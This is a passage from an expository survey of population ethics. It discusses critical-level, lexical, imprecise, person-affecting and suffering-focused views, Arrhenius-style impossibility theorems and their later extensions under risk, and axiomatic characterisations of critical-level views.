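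Such compromises, known as variable-value views, all face a different problem. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) required two leading versions to satisfy a very weak instance of the idea that extra good lives do no harm. Given plausible figures for how many people ever live and how well, both theories then behave almost like the total view. Anyone who rejected the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion would find the implications of these two theories repugnant too.

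Critical-level views lead to the Sadistic Conclusion too. With a critical level of 5, adding 1,000 lives at level 1 counts as −4,000, while adding ten lives at −100 counts as −1,050, so adding the ten terrible lives is better. A critical-level theorist can reply that both additions are bad, so the view favours adding nobody. That reply works only when adding nobody is possible, and the ranking also has to cover cases where it isn't.

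Lowering the critical level means the theory treats fewer good lives as a loss, but it makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. With the level at 5, ten people at level 100 have a value of 950 and 951 people at level 6 have a value of 951, so the theory ranks the larger population higher. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if a life at level 6 is clearly better than barely worth living. That claim is easier to believe about lives just above a higher critical level.

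### Lexical views

Thomas notes that any separable ranking amounts to a kind of sum, though the things summed need not be ordinary numbers. Such a ranking can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by including a critical level or by being lexical, so that some amount of higher goods outweighs any amount of lower goods. Thomas and Carlson (*On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, 2015) independently arrived at nearly the same lexical theory.

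In their model a welfare level is a pair of whole numbers, which Thomas nicknames love and money. The life with more love is better, and money matters only when love is equal. A neutral life is (0, 0), an excellent life has at least one unit of love, and a drab life has no love and a little money. To compare populations, we add up love and money separately and apply the same rule to the sums. This is in effect the total view, with pairs of numbers in place of single numbers.

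Ten people at (1, 0) have a total of (10, 0). A trillion people at (0, 3) have a total of (0, 3 trillion), which is lower, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Adding terrible lives at (−1, 0) to the trillion people lowers their total further, so the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false too. Since a life worth living always raises the total, the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow.

Arrhenius's proofs fail here because they assume finite fine-grainedness, which means that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level to any lower one. Taking away one unit of money at a time from (1, 0) gives (1, −1), (1, −2), (1, −3) and so on without end. All of these levels are higher than (0, 3), so no number of these steps reaches it. Finite fine-grainedness is therefore false, even though every step is slight and every level has another just below it.

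A life with one unit of "love" may be much better than a life with none, because "love" is only a convenient nickname. Infinitely many welfare levels lie between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and nothing in the theory places those two levels close together.

Arrhenius had considered two possibilities, that there are finitely many welfare levels between any two or that there is always another level in between. The love-and-money order fits neither. Carlson points out that Arrhenius's doubt about infinitely fine shades of welfare supports only the claim that each level has a next one, which is true of this order. Assuming that there is always another level in between doesn't rescue the ladder either. The order meets that assumption if both components can be any real number, but slight steps still never lead from one amount of love to another.

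Without finite fine-grainedness, the lexical view meets every condition of the first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems. The Quantity Condition holds because one extra person makes up for a slight drop in welfare: eleven people at (1, −5) have a total of (11, −55), which is higher than the (10, 0) total of ten people at (1, 0). General Non-Extreme Priority holds because raising a single drab life to an excellent one adds love, which outweighs anybody's slight loss of money. Non-Elitism holds because the loser gives up some units of money and each gainer receives at least one, so enough gainers always make up for the loss. The four proofs remain valid, but they establish only that these conditions cannot all hold together with finite fine-grainedness.

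The lexical view doesn't defeat the second and third theorems in the same way, because it violates one of their explicit conditions, Inequality Aversion. If ten people are at (1, 0) and C people are at (0, 1), the total is (10, C). If everyone is at (0, 2) instead, the total contains no love, so the lexical view ranks the unequal population as better however large C is.

Carlson and Thomas both think we can do without this condition. Carlson imagines giving the people at the bottom one extra second of mild pleasure each, and denies that enough such seconds must matter more than raising a great many people to the highest level imaginable. Thomas asks whether all-but-imperceptible benefits could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. They add that the condition has little to do with inequality. The ordinary total view and the lexical view are both indifferent to how welfare is distributed,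 but only the total view satisfies the condition. Arrhenius later called its name a bit misleading. His best argument for the condition derived it from Non-Elitism and finite fine-grainedness, so denying the latter makes the second and third theorems less convincing without refuting them.

*The repugnant conclusion can be avoided with moral intuitions intact* presents an ordering of this general kind as meeting Parfit's requirements for Theory X. People who find Inequality Aversion intuitive will not agree that this ordering preserves their intuitions.

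Much therefore depends on whether welfare has this structure. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though each drab day would have some constant value. Griffin held that fifty years at a very high level of welfare outrank any number of years barely worth living. Carlson offers an explanation that doesn't require one good to trump another. Perhaps an excellent life needs most of a long list of goods, such as friendship, knowledge, freedom and the appreciation of beauty. Adding more of the same good can always improve an impoverished life slightly, but will never make it excellent. For that, the life must at some point gain a new kind of good, and that step may not be slight.

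Thomas gives the best argument on the other side, which compares two lives. The first has a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and the second has one minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. Shortening the pleasure by a millisecond at a time leads from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps, and each step is surely slight. Carlson's explanation doesn't fit this case, because no step introduces a new kind of good. A defender of the list could reply that the first life was never excellent, because it lacked everything else on the list, but a hedonist can't say this. Thomas concludes that the impossibility theorems pose real difficulties, and that it would be uncomfortable to rest population ethics on denying finite fine-grainedness.

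Lexical views also have costs that Arrhenius's conditions don't mention. Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues against the whole family, and one of the problems is easy to see in the love-and-money model. One excellent life together with ten trillion lives at (0, −1) has a total of (1, −10 trillion), which is higher than the (0, 0) of an empty world. For the sake of a single excellent life, it would be worth creating any number of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing. (*A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* raises a different problem, about where in a series of slightly worse lives the break comes.)

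### Incomparability, imprecision and vagueness

One can also deny that every pair of populations has a definite ranking, and leave the structure of welfare unchanged. The simplest way is to replace the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to 5, and to count one population as better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. Consider again the choice between adding 1,000 lives at 1 and adding ten at −100. With the level at 0, adding the good lives scores 1,000 and adding the terrible lives scores −1,000. With the level at 5, adding the good lives scores −4,000 and adding the terrible lives scores −1,050. Neither addition scores higher at every level, so neither is better, and the theory no longer implies that we should prefer adding the terrible lives.

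This is an improvement, but it doesn't satisfy Weak Non-Sadism, which requires that adding the good lives be at least as good. The range has the same effect on the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at 100 are worse than 1,000 people at 3 when the level is 0 and better when it is 5, so neither world is better on this theory. This won't satisfy someone who is sure that the world of excellent lives is better.

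Parfit's last and more ambitious proposal was that two things can be imprecisely equal. For example, there may be no precise answer to whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, though Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. Unlike exact equality, this relation isn't transitive, so A can be imprecisely equal to B, and B to C, when A is not imprecisely equal to C. Parfit first attributed the imprecision to differences in population size. After criticism from Arrhenius, he attributed it to conflicts between values, especially between the quality of the best things in people's lives and the quantity of welfare.

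This blocks the argument by small steps. A larger population at a slightly lower level would be only imprecisely equal to the original, not better, so the steps don't establish how the first and last populations in the series compare. Parfit thereby gave up the Quantity Condition, and he gave up Inequality Aversion in the same way. In his example, the best-off fall from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises to 99, and he proposed that the result is no better than before. He granted that this is implausible by itself but found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

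Arrhenius replies in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that there may be no conflict of values in that example. The best things in life get slightly worse for one group and better for the other, so quality, equality and total welfare could all favour the change. He also uses Roller-Coaster Z, a case that Parfit mentioned and set aside. Everyone in this population has the best things in life, but also suffers so much that their lives are barely worth living, as in a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones. Since these people still have the best things, the loss of those things can't explain why a huge population of such lives is no better than a small population of excellent ones.

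Parfit might have accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for roller-coaster lives and rejected it only for drab ones. Arrhenius shows that this compromise fails. For any roller-coaster population, there could be a drab population of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off. By Egalitarian Dominance the drab population is better, so if the roller-coaster population is better than a population of excellent lives, the drab population is too.

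Arrhenius's last point concerns Non-Elitism, which involves only a slight loss to one well-off person. He argues that even if the comparison is imprecise when one person gains, adding more gainers should eventually settle it. A defender of Parfit's view therefore has to reject Non-Elitism as well, or explain how the comparison could stay imprecise no matter how many people gain.

Thomas has another objection, based on risk. Let A be a world of excellent lives, Z a larger world of drab ones, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many people. Parfit held that each life worth living adds value that doesn't diminish, so Z+ is better than Z. He also held that A is better than both. Most people would judge a gamble that gives A with a small enough probability, and Z otherwise, to be worse than Z+ for certain. Suppose the gamble is worse when the chance of A is one in a hundred. Then the gap between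 A and Z can't be enormously larger than the gap between Z+ and Z; Thomas allows it to be up to a million times larger. But if value doesn't diminish, a world with a trillion times as many drab lives as Z+ is better than Z by more than that margin, so it is better than A. The argument compares only rough sizes, so imprecision doesn't obviously block it.

Thomas prefers to appeal to vagueness. No single millimetre separates tall trees from the rest, yet we don't conclude that every tree is tall. He illustrates the idea with a theory that ranks populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and uses total welfare only to break ties. If "very good" starts at exactly 50, ten people at 50 are better than any number at 49, which violates the Quantity Condition. But if "very good" has no sharp boundary, the condition doesn't definitely fail at any pair of neighbouring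 levels. The same goes for Non-Elitism. Only Inequality Aversion fails outright, since levelling everyone down to a drab life removes every very good life wherever the boundary lies.

This explains why the conditions seem true at every step even though they can't all be true, but it doesn't supply a theory people would want to hold. Thomas says his models don't seem very promising in themselves, and that some pessimism is still warranted.

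### Giving up transitivity

Someone who wants to keep all the conditions and finite fine-grainedness can deny that "better than" is transitive. Thomas reports that the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels draw this conclusion from small-step arguments. On their view, each step from the excellent lives to the drab ones can be an improvement even though the last population is worse than the first.

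The drawback is that the populations then form a circle in which each is worse than another, so none is best. Someone who kept exchanging one population for a better one would eventually return to the one they started with. Temkin and Rachels can accept Arrhenius's conclusion, because a population axiology is a ranking and they deny that there is one. But many philosophers regard transitivity as part of what "better" means, and Thomas warns that giving it up could leave practical reasoning in disarray.

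It also doesn't dispose of the two theorems that Arrhenius restated in terms of wrong choices. Carlson notes that both include a version of Inequality Aversion, according to which levelling down is wrong only if leaving the inequality in place is also wrong. A lexical theorist can reject that premise for the reasons already given, but someone who gave up transitivity to keep Inequality Aversion would find it harder to reject.

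### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thomas gives the example of a planet that will be painlessly vaporised next year. The people alive can prevent this, allowing a thousand more generations to live, but only by enduring suffering that is slightly worse for each of them than a painless death. If the good lives of future people give us no reason to create them, the present generation should let the planet be vaporised.

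Broome's argument showed that "neutral" can't mean equally good. A natural alternative is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But this neutrality is hard to contain. Start with ten people at 100, and compare two changes:

- Add one person at 100, so that there are eleven people at 100.
- Raise the ten to 101 and add one person at 5.

The population of eleven people at 100 is better than the unequal one because it has the same number of people, perfect equality and a higher total (1,100 against 1,015). If the unequal population were at least as good as the original ten people, the equal one would have to be better than the original. But under neutrality, adding a happy person at 100 is not an improvement. So the unequal population isn't at least as good as the original, even though all ten original people gained and the newcomer has a good life. This violates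 the stronger form of Dominance Addition.

A theory that ignores the welfare of possible people altogether would protect that benefit, but it would also be neutral between creating good lives and creating bad ones, which Thomas says violates a version of Non-Sadism. Many people with person-affecting sympathies instead think that we have strong reason not to create miserable people and little or no reason to create happy ones. Thomas sketches two theories that make neutrality relatively plausible, but suspects that the best version will have to depart further from the usual principles for ranking outcomes.

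### Suffering-focused views

Knutsson's basic principle is that good lives never make up for other people's suffering, so he calls Arrhenius's theorems "non-issues". The last four theorems all assume Non-Extreme Priority or its general form, which allows gains for people whose lives are already good to compensate for making someone else's bad life worse. Knutsson thinks a satisfactory theory must forbid such trades, so in his view a proof that assumes they are allowed can't show that satisfactory theories are impossible. In the first two theorems, he rejects the Quantity Condition and Dominance Addition because he doesn't believe positive welfare exists.

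Knutsson follows the philosopher Clark Wolf, who in the 1990s proposed ranking outcomes by how much misery they contain and using other principles only to break ties. Knutsson also cites Christoph Fehige, who compared a person's satisfied preferences to water in a full barrel. Removing a glass of water makes the barrel less full, and a full barrel can't be made fuller. Likewise, a person with one frustrated desire is slightly worse than no person at all, and a person with no frustrated desires is no better. It follows that no world is better than an empty one. Knutsson accepts this, and he doesn't count it against a theory if it implies that having children is wrong.

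Less radical versions escape less completely. Suppose someone ranks populations by misery first, but believes in positive welfare and breaks ties by total welfare. If neither a population of ten excellent lives nor one of 1,001 drab lives contains any misery, the tie-break favours the drab lives. This theory avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion but not the Repugnant Conclusion, so its defender still has to reject a premise of the first two theorems.

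Defenders of General Non-Extreme Priority can reply that the condition requires much less than Knutsson's description suggests, since it involves a loss as small as a gram of chocolate. Anyone who rejects the condition as completely as Knutsson does has to hold that no number of excellent lives could compensate for that loss when the person's life is already bad.

Knutsson can reply that small trades add up. Arrhenius acknowledged that applying the condition repeatedly lets enough excellent lives compensate for any number of terrible ones, and that some theorists would find this troubling. If that result is unacceptable, so is at least one of the trades that lead to it. Someone who objects only to severe suffering has to say which trade, and faces the same problem of small steps as the lexical theorist. Knutsson avoids the problem by refusing every trade, even the first and mildest.

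He is therefore objecting to a premise that he and some others never held, so the theorems don't rule out any view they wanted to keep. This doesn't show that the premise is false. People who think a flourishing world with one slightly bad life is better than no world at all have a reason to keep the idea that good lives can compensate for suffering, and they still face the conflict among the remaining conditions.

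| View | What it rejects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The conditions against the Repugnant and Very Repugnant Conclusions | Enough drab lives outweigh excellent lives, and terrible ones too |
| Average and Theory X′ | Quantity, Dominance Addition, Non-Sadism and Weak Non-Sadism | Adding suffering lives can be better than adding good ones |
| Critical-level | The same four conditions | The same, and some lives worth living count as a loss |
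| Lexical total | Finite fine-grainedness and Inequality Aversion | One excellent life outweighs any number of slightly bad ones |
| Critical range from zero | Weak Non-Sadism and the conditions against the Repugnant Conclusion, where they require "at least as good" | It cannot say that excellent lives are better than enough drab ones |
| Parfit's imprecise view | Quantity and Inequality Aversion, and apparently Non-Elitism | Small losses to the best-off can block large gains to others |
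| Vague threshold | Inequality Aversion; Quantity and Non-Elitism never definitely fail | Very good lives take priority over any number of lesser ones |
| Non-transitive | Transitivity | There may be no best outcome, only a circle of improvements |
| Person-affecting | Dominance Addition or a version of Non-Sadism | Neutral additions can cancel benefits to existing people |
| Suffering-focused (Knutsson) | Non-Extreme Priority and its general form, Quantity and Dominance Addition | No world is better than an empty one |

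## Have later theorems closed the ways out?

Several of the surviving views depend on denying an assumption that Arrhenius's proofs need. Since about 2020, philosophers and economists have taken these assumptions one at a time and tried to prove that the conflict returns without them. Lexical views were an obvious target after *Some possibilities in population axiology* (Thomas 2018) drew attention to how much the proofs assume about small steps in welfare. Another possible way out was to object that the theorems rank populations that are certain to exist if we choose them, when in practice we are never certain which population will result.

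### Removing certainty

A government choosing a climate policy doesn't know how many people will live as a result, or how well, so it chooses between prospects. A prospect specifies which population would result in each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. A prospect is trivial if one population is certain to result, and non-trivial if at least two populations have some chance of resulting.

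Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2020), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, explain why uncertainty might seem to offer a way out of the theorems. The usual conditions apply only to comparisons between populations, so they can't conflict over gambles between populations. Since real choices are between gambles, a consistent ranking of gambles would be enough for practical purposes. There is also a precedent in game theory, where some games have an equilibrium only if players can choose at random.

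The conflict returns once a principle connects the ranking of gambles to the ranking of populations. Arrhenius and Stefánsson propose one called Population State Dominance. On this principle, a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every state, and better if it also turns out better in some state with a positive probability. Suppose that under one policy Ann is certain to have a life at −100, while under another her life is at −100 if a coin lands heads and at 100 if it lands tails. The second policy is better because it turns out equally well on heads and better on tails.

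They apply this to Arrhenius's first theorem, in which a series of slightly worse-off but larger populations leads from excellent lives to drab ones. Each population becomes the tails outcome of a gamble on the same coin, while heads produces the same arbitrary population in every gamble. Tails produces ten people at level 100 in the first gamble, a larger population at 99 in the second, and so on down to level 2. In the last gamble, tails produces as many people as in the one before, but at level 3. The Quantity Condition makes each tails outcome down to level 2 at least as good as the one before, and Egalitarian Dominance makes the last step an improvement. Population State Dominance then makes the last gamble better than the first. But if ten excellent lives are at least as good as any number of drab ones, the first gamble must be at least as good as the last.

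The contradiction arises for any probability of tails strictly between zero and one, and the other theorems can be converted in the same way. The proof doesn't assume that every pair of prospects is comparable. It also doesn't assume that we should weight outcomes by their probabilities and add them up, so a risk-averse theory leads to the same conflict if it satisfies dominance and transitivity.

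Someone could reject Population State Dominance. It implies that if two populations of different people are equally good, an even chance of either is as good as one of them for certain. The even chance may seem better because it gives more people a chance to exist. Arrhenius and Stefánsson answer that anyone who prefers it cares about something besides welfare and probability, and their comparisons hold everything else equal. They also offer a second theorem that assumes dominance only for the comparisons the proof uses.

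Their third theorem does not use dominance. One of its conditions allows us to lower the chance of an excellent population somewhat, provided we add enough people to the drab population that would otherwise result. The other condition limits how much of that chance we may give up for more drab lives. The two conflict only if repeated reductions eventually exceed that limit, and reductions of a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on never total more than a ninth. Arrhenius and Stefánsson rule out such an endless series by assuming finitely many states. Without that assumption, the first condition would have to guarantee a reduction of some fixed size for the conflict to follow.

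These results show that uncertainty by itself cannot reconcile the conditions. They don't refute views that already reject one of the conditions about populations, as the total view does. They also don't refute lexical views, because Arrhenius and Stefánsson represent welfare by ordinary numbers and so assume finite fine-grainedness from the start.

Risk creates new difficulties for the familiar views. The natural way to extend them to risky choices is to multiply the value of each possible population by its probability and add the results. Suppose we must choose between ten people at 100 for certain, a total of 1,000, and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten people at −100 and a 0.1% chance of two million people at 1. The gamble's expected total is −999 + 2,000 = 1,001, so the total view favours it even though it will almost certainly produce nothing but suffering. The average view has a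 similar problem. It favours a 99.9% chance of a drab population at 1 and a 0.1% chance of a population at 100,000 over a certain population at 100, because the gamble's expected average is about 101.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson acknowledge that such results come partly from the way expected values treat risk. They also suggest that average and critical-level theorists could escape the second kind by supposing a limit to how well a life can go. That would help the average view but not a critical-level view, on which value also grows with the number of people above the critical level. A tiny chance of enough people at 100 would then have the same effect.

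### Small steps in probability

Thornley's 2021 theorem uses risk for a different purpose, to avoid assuming finite fine-grainedness. Lexical theorists deny that assumption because they think small steps can't cross a certain gap in welfare. In an example by the philosopher Roger Crisp, each extra day of mild pleasure makes an oyster's life slightly better, but no number of days makes it as good as the life of the composer Joseph Haydn.

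Thornley argues that a person's *chance* of falling across the gap can still grow in small steps. In the love-and-money model, suppose one person is at (1, 0), with one unit of love and no money, and a billion others are at (0, 1). We repeatedly raise the first person's risk of falling to (0, 2) by one in a million, and each time, in return, 1,000 more of the others rise from (0, 1) to (0, 2) for certain.

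| Steps taken | First person's chance of keeping love | Others at (0, 2) | Others at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 500,000,000 | 500,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

If no step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the last row is at least as good as the first. But the population in both rows is certain, and the lexical view ranks the first higher because it contains love and the last doesn't. A lexical theorist therefore has to reject at least one step. A theorist who compares expected love first, and expected money only to break ties, has to reject all of them.

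These steps rely on a condition called Risky Non-Elitism. It says that, for a drop from one level to the next on a chosen scale, raising some number of worse-off people to the lower level makes up for some fixed increase in one person's risk of the drop. The same increase must be acceptable whatever the person's risk already is, and it must be one divided by a whole number, so that repeating it eventually makes the drop certain. It can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley calculates that if a coin with that chance of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³.

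A second condition, Risky General Non-Extreme Priority, treats the other small sacrifice in Arrhenius's sixth theorem in the same way. Raising enough people from drab lives to excellent ones must be able to compensate for a small enough increase in one person's risk of a drop. The simple lexical view accepts this condition, since enough excellent lives add more love than the risk takes away. The only condition the view fails is Risky Non-Elitism.

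Thornley uses the two risky conditions to derive the original ones for a finite scale of welfare levels that can contain a large gap. The rest of the proof is Arrhenius's, with the stronger form of Weak Quality Addition that Thomas's correction requires. Thornley also adapts the other five theorems. In the second and third, Risky Non-Elitism implies Inequality Aversion, which Carlson and Thomas had rejected.

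The proof requires only two assumptions about risk, that some uncertain prospects are at least as good as others and that this relation is transitive. A lexical theorist could rank only outcomes that are certain, but such a ranking would guide no actual decision. Thornley gives the example of a minister considering cheaper childcare, who can't be sure which population will exist with or without the policy.

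Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If chances of love below some cut-off don't count, one of the million steps takes the first person from just above the cut-off to just below it, and no gain in money can make up for that. If small *differences* in probability don't count, every step is acceptable and the conclusion follows. Thomas appealed to vagueness in answering some of the older theorems, but it helps less here because the first person has just two possible lives, one clearly very good and the other clearly less good than that.

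Lexical theorists' remaining option is to insist that some tiny risk of losing love outweighs any gain in money. They can point out that they already think no such gain makes up for the certain loss of love, and that a million tiny risks add up to a certain loss. This is consistent, but nearly anything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of love, so lower goods such as money would hardly ever decide which prospect is better.

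The theorem adds no new objection to the total view, which still violates only the condition against adding terrible and drab lives. In an online discussion of *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, the economist Dean Spears praised Thornley for closing an apparent loophole. He then argued that a satisfactory theory is possible if we stop requiring it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley agreed that a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion can be satisfactory, and explained that his title was a play on one of Arrhenius's. Knutsson can also keep his view, because someone who denies that good lives ever make up for other people's suffering has no reason to make an exception for small risks of suffering.

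Baker argues against lexical views without appealing to risk. The argument uses a series of lives that runs from a long life of agony to a life containing one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before it or very slightly less painful. If enough lives of agony are worse than any number of the mildest lives, then a few principles about adding lives, which most lexical theorists accept, imply that somewhere in the series are two neighbours where no number of the milder lives is worse than even one of the worse lives. Baker finds this incredible when the two lives are so similar, and concludes that enough barely bad lives are worse than any given number of hellish ones.

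Now suppose that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones, and that ten heavenly lives are better than any number of barely good ones. However many hellish lives there are, some number of barely bad lives would be worse, some number of barely good lives would outweigh those, and ten heavenly lives would be better still. So ten heavenly lives outweigh any number of hellish ones. Baker calls this kind of result the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. The love-and-money view treats a loss of love as worse than any loss of money. This avoids the conclusion but implies a sharp break somewhere in the series of painful lives.

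### Doing without harmless additions again

Other work has returned to the assumption that extra good lives do no harm. The philosopher Jacob Nebel had argued for the Repugnant Conclusion by starting from what is good for a single person. His most controversial premise was that it is better for someone to receive an extra chance of existing with a life worth living. *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion* (Francis 2023) rebuilds the argument without that premise. Francis's Additive Impossibility Result, which he proved after Thornley's theorem appeared, makes a similar repair to Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

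Arrhenius had replaced the Mere Addition Principle with Weak Non-Sadism, which says that there is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living. Francis argues that this is a smaller concession than it seems, because people who reject Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have a principled reason to reject Weak Non-Sadism too. They think that adding enough drab lives to a world of trillions of excellent ones makes it worse than a world where everybody's life is drab. Adding a few terrible lives instead may well leave it no worse than the drab world. If so, adding the terrible lives is better than adding the drab ones, and Weak Non-Sadism is false.

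Francis uses a condition, Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism, that doesn't involve adding lives to a population. It requires only that some population of bad lives be worse, by itself, than any population of good lives. The average view fails Weak Non-Sadism but meets this condition, because any population of bad lives has a negative average and any population of good lives has a positive one.

In exchange, he strengthens the condition against repugnance. His Additive Anti-Repugnance Condition requires that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives be better than adding certain terrible lives along with any number of drab ones. Francis defends the "whoever else exists" clause with an example. If we think an excellent future for humanity is better than a larger, drab one, we shouldn't change our minds on learning that aliens will exist in an unreachable part of the universe whichever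 future we get.

The remaining conditions are General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority, finite fine-grainedness and Acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity and forbids a series of improvements that returns to its starting point. In the following example, adding ten excellent lives is better than adding ten lives at −101 and any number of lives at 2, and the numbers for the other trades come from the total view. Each population is supposed to be better than the one above it.

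| Population | Total | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 403,010 at 1 | 403,010 | |
| 400,000 at 2, 3,010 at −101 | 495,990 | General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 10 at 100, 3,000 at −101 | −302,000 | Additive Anti-Repugnance |
| 3,010 at −100 | −301,000 | General Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 403,010 at 1 | 403,010 | Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism |

In the third row, 3,000 people at −101 are unaffected, while ten excellent lives replace ten terrible lives and 400,000 drab ones. The ten people at the top then drop to −100, which raises everyone else by one level. A population in which everybody suffers is worse than one in which everybody has a life worth living, and this comparison returns the series to its starting point.

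The step to the third row makes things worse on both the total view and the average view. The total falls by almost 800,000. On the average view, when the background population is at −101, adding anyone at level 2 raises the average a great deal, so adding a crowd of drab lives is better than adding ten excellent ones. The average view thus avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for whole populations but implies it for additions to some backgrounds. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show that this dependence on the background is systematic, because the average view's verdicts converge on those of a critical-level view as the unaffected population grows. They argue that the real background may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

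Average theorists can reply that background populations do matter, as their view has always implied. Critical-level theorists are in a less comfortable position because they must reject Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism. On their view, a large enough population with lives slightly above neutral is worse than a given number of people in agony, even when nobody else exists. Francis thinks this is reason enough to reject critical-level views.

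Lexical theorists can still deny finite fine-grainedness, but Francis offers a new argument for it. Starting from any life, we can repeatedly make one second slightly more painful or add one more second of pain. Each change seems small, but enough of them turn the life into an arbitrarily long one of constant torture, which is worse than any other finite life. Carlson had suggested that a little more pain could sometimes cause a sharp drop in welfare by crossing a threshold. Francis considers whether intense pain could do this by ruling out some important good, but he thinks such goods fade gradually. If agony is distracting enough to destroy someone's capacity to enjoy friendship, slightly less agony will already have destroyed most of it.

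Denying finite fine-grainedness may not be enough. Thornley derived General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority by considering small risks, and the same method should let Francis's proof work without that assumption. Francis himself thinks the probabilistic versions make the two conditions harder to reject. For those who still want to reject one, he suggests treating some trades as incomparable or indeterminate, or allowing the comparison to change when other alternatives are available, but he doubts that any of these options helps much. He accepts a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, though he doesn't expect many others to do the same.

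He also shows why it is hard to accept only the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. By the first step in the table, a population of 400,000 people at 2 and 3,010 at −101 is better than one of 403,010 people at 1. If the second population is better than some population of excellent lives, so is the first. This argument uses no condition about additions, so it applies even to people who escape the fifth theorem by rejecting Dominance Addition. To accept only the ordinary conclusion, they have to reject either a principle about trades within a fixed population or finite fine-grainedness.

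### Proposals since then

Economists have closed some ways out and proposed others. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a large class of variable-value theories, the family that includes Ng's compromise between total and average welfare. They proved that, given a mild assumption about limits, any theory in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Someone who wants to avoid both conclusions could still reject the assumption about limits or look for a theory outside the class.

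The same three economists, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), also propose a new family of incomplete rankings in *Population ethics with thresholds*. They start from a critical-level view, but a population counts as at least as good as another only if its value is higher by a margin that depends on the difference in size. Suppose the critical level is 2 and the margin is 2 for each person of difference. Ten people at 100 have a value of 980, and 1,000 people at 3 have a value of 1,000. The larger population's value is higher by only 20, and the margin for 990 extra people is 1,980, so the larger population isn't better. Adding more people at 3 wouldn't change this, because each one adds 1 to the value and 2 to the margin.

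With these margins, the theory is equivalent to a critical range from 0 to 4, so it doesn't rank the ten excellent lives above the thousand drab ones either. Other margins give different rankings.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) presents a class of orderings that avoids both conclusions while keeping standard axioms of population economics. This doesn't contradict Arrhenius, whose theorems impose conditions beyond avoiding those two conclusions. If finite fine-grainedness holds, any ordering in the class still violates at least one condition in each of his theorems, and its defenders have to justify giving up that condition rather than another.

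## Has formal work in population ethics also given positive results?

Economists have proved positive results about population for as long as philosophers have proved negative ones. The simplest kind is a possibility theorem, which shows that at least one theory meets every condition on a list. A characterisation theorem is more informative, because it shows that exactly one theory, or one family of theories, meets the conditions. Anyone who accepts the conditions then has to accept that theory, or one from that family.

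### Conditions that single out critical-level views

Blackorby and Donaldson derived a family of critical-level views from axioms in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984), published the same year as Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) sets out a later version of the argument, which starts with a complete and transitive ranking and four basic conditions.

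- Strong Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and in one of them somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, that outcome is better.
- Continuity: trade-offs within a population of fixed size are gradual, with no sudden jumps from better to worse.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which welfare level.
- Existence of critical levels: for every population, there is some welfare level at which adding one person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before.

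The total and average views both meet all four conditions, so these conditions don't narrow the choice much. The decisive addition is existence independence, a form of separability. It requires that if some people are equally well off in two outcomes, the ranking of those outcomes not depend on how well off these people are or whether they exist.

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate existence independence with a case adapted from Parfit. A parent at level 6 has a disabled child whose welfare will be 0 without extra help. The parent can use the family's resources to raise that child to 5, or have a second child at 6 and leave the first at 0. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the averages are 5 with one child and 4 with two, so the average view favours helping the disabled child. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the average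 view favours having the second child. A theory that meets existence independence lets the parent ignore Euclid. Whatever his life was like, the total view favours having the second child by 12 to 11, and a critical-level view with c at 2 favours helping the first by 7 to 6.

The only theories that satisfy all five conditions are the critical-level views, in a slightly generalised form that allows a theory to give extra weight to the worse-off. To see why the critical level has to be constant, suppose that adding someone at level 5 to a certain population leaves things equally good. The existing people are equally well off with and without the newcomer, so the comparison can't depend on them. We can replace them with any other population, and adding a newcomer at 5 will still leave things equally good. Similar reasoning, together with continuity, shows that the value of a population is a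 sum of contributions, one from each person.

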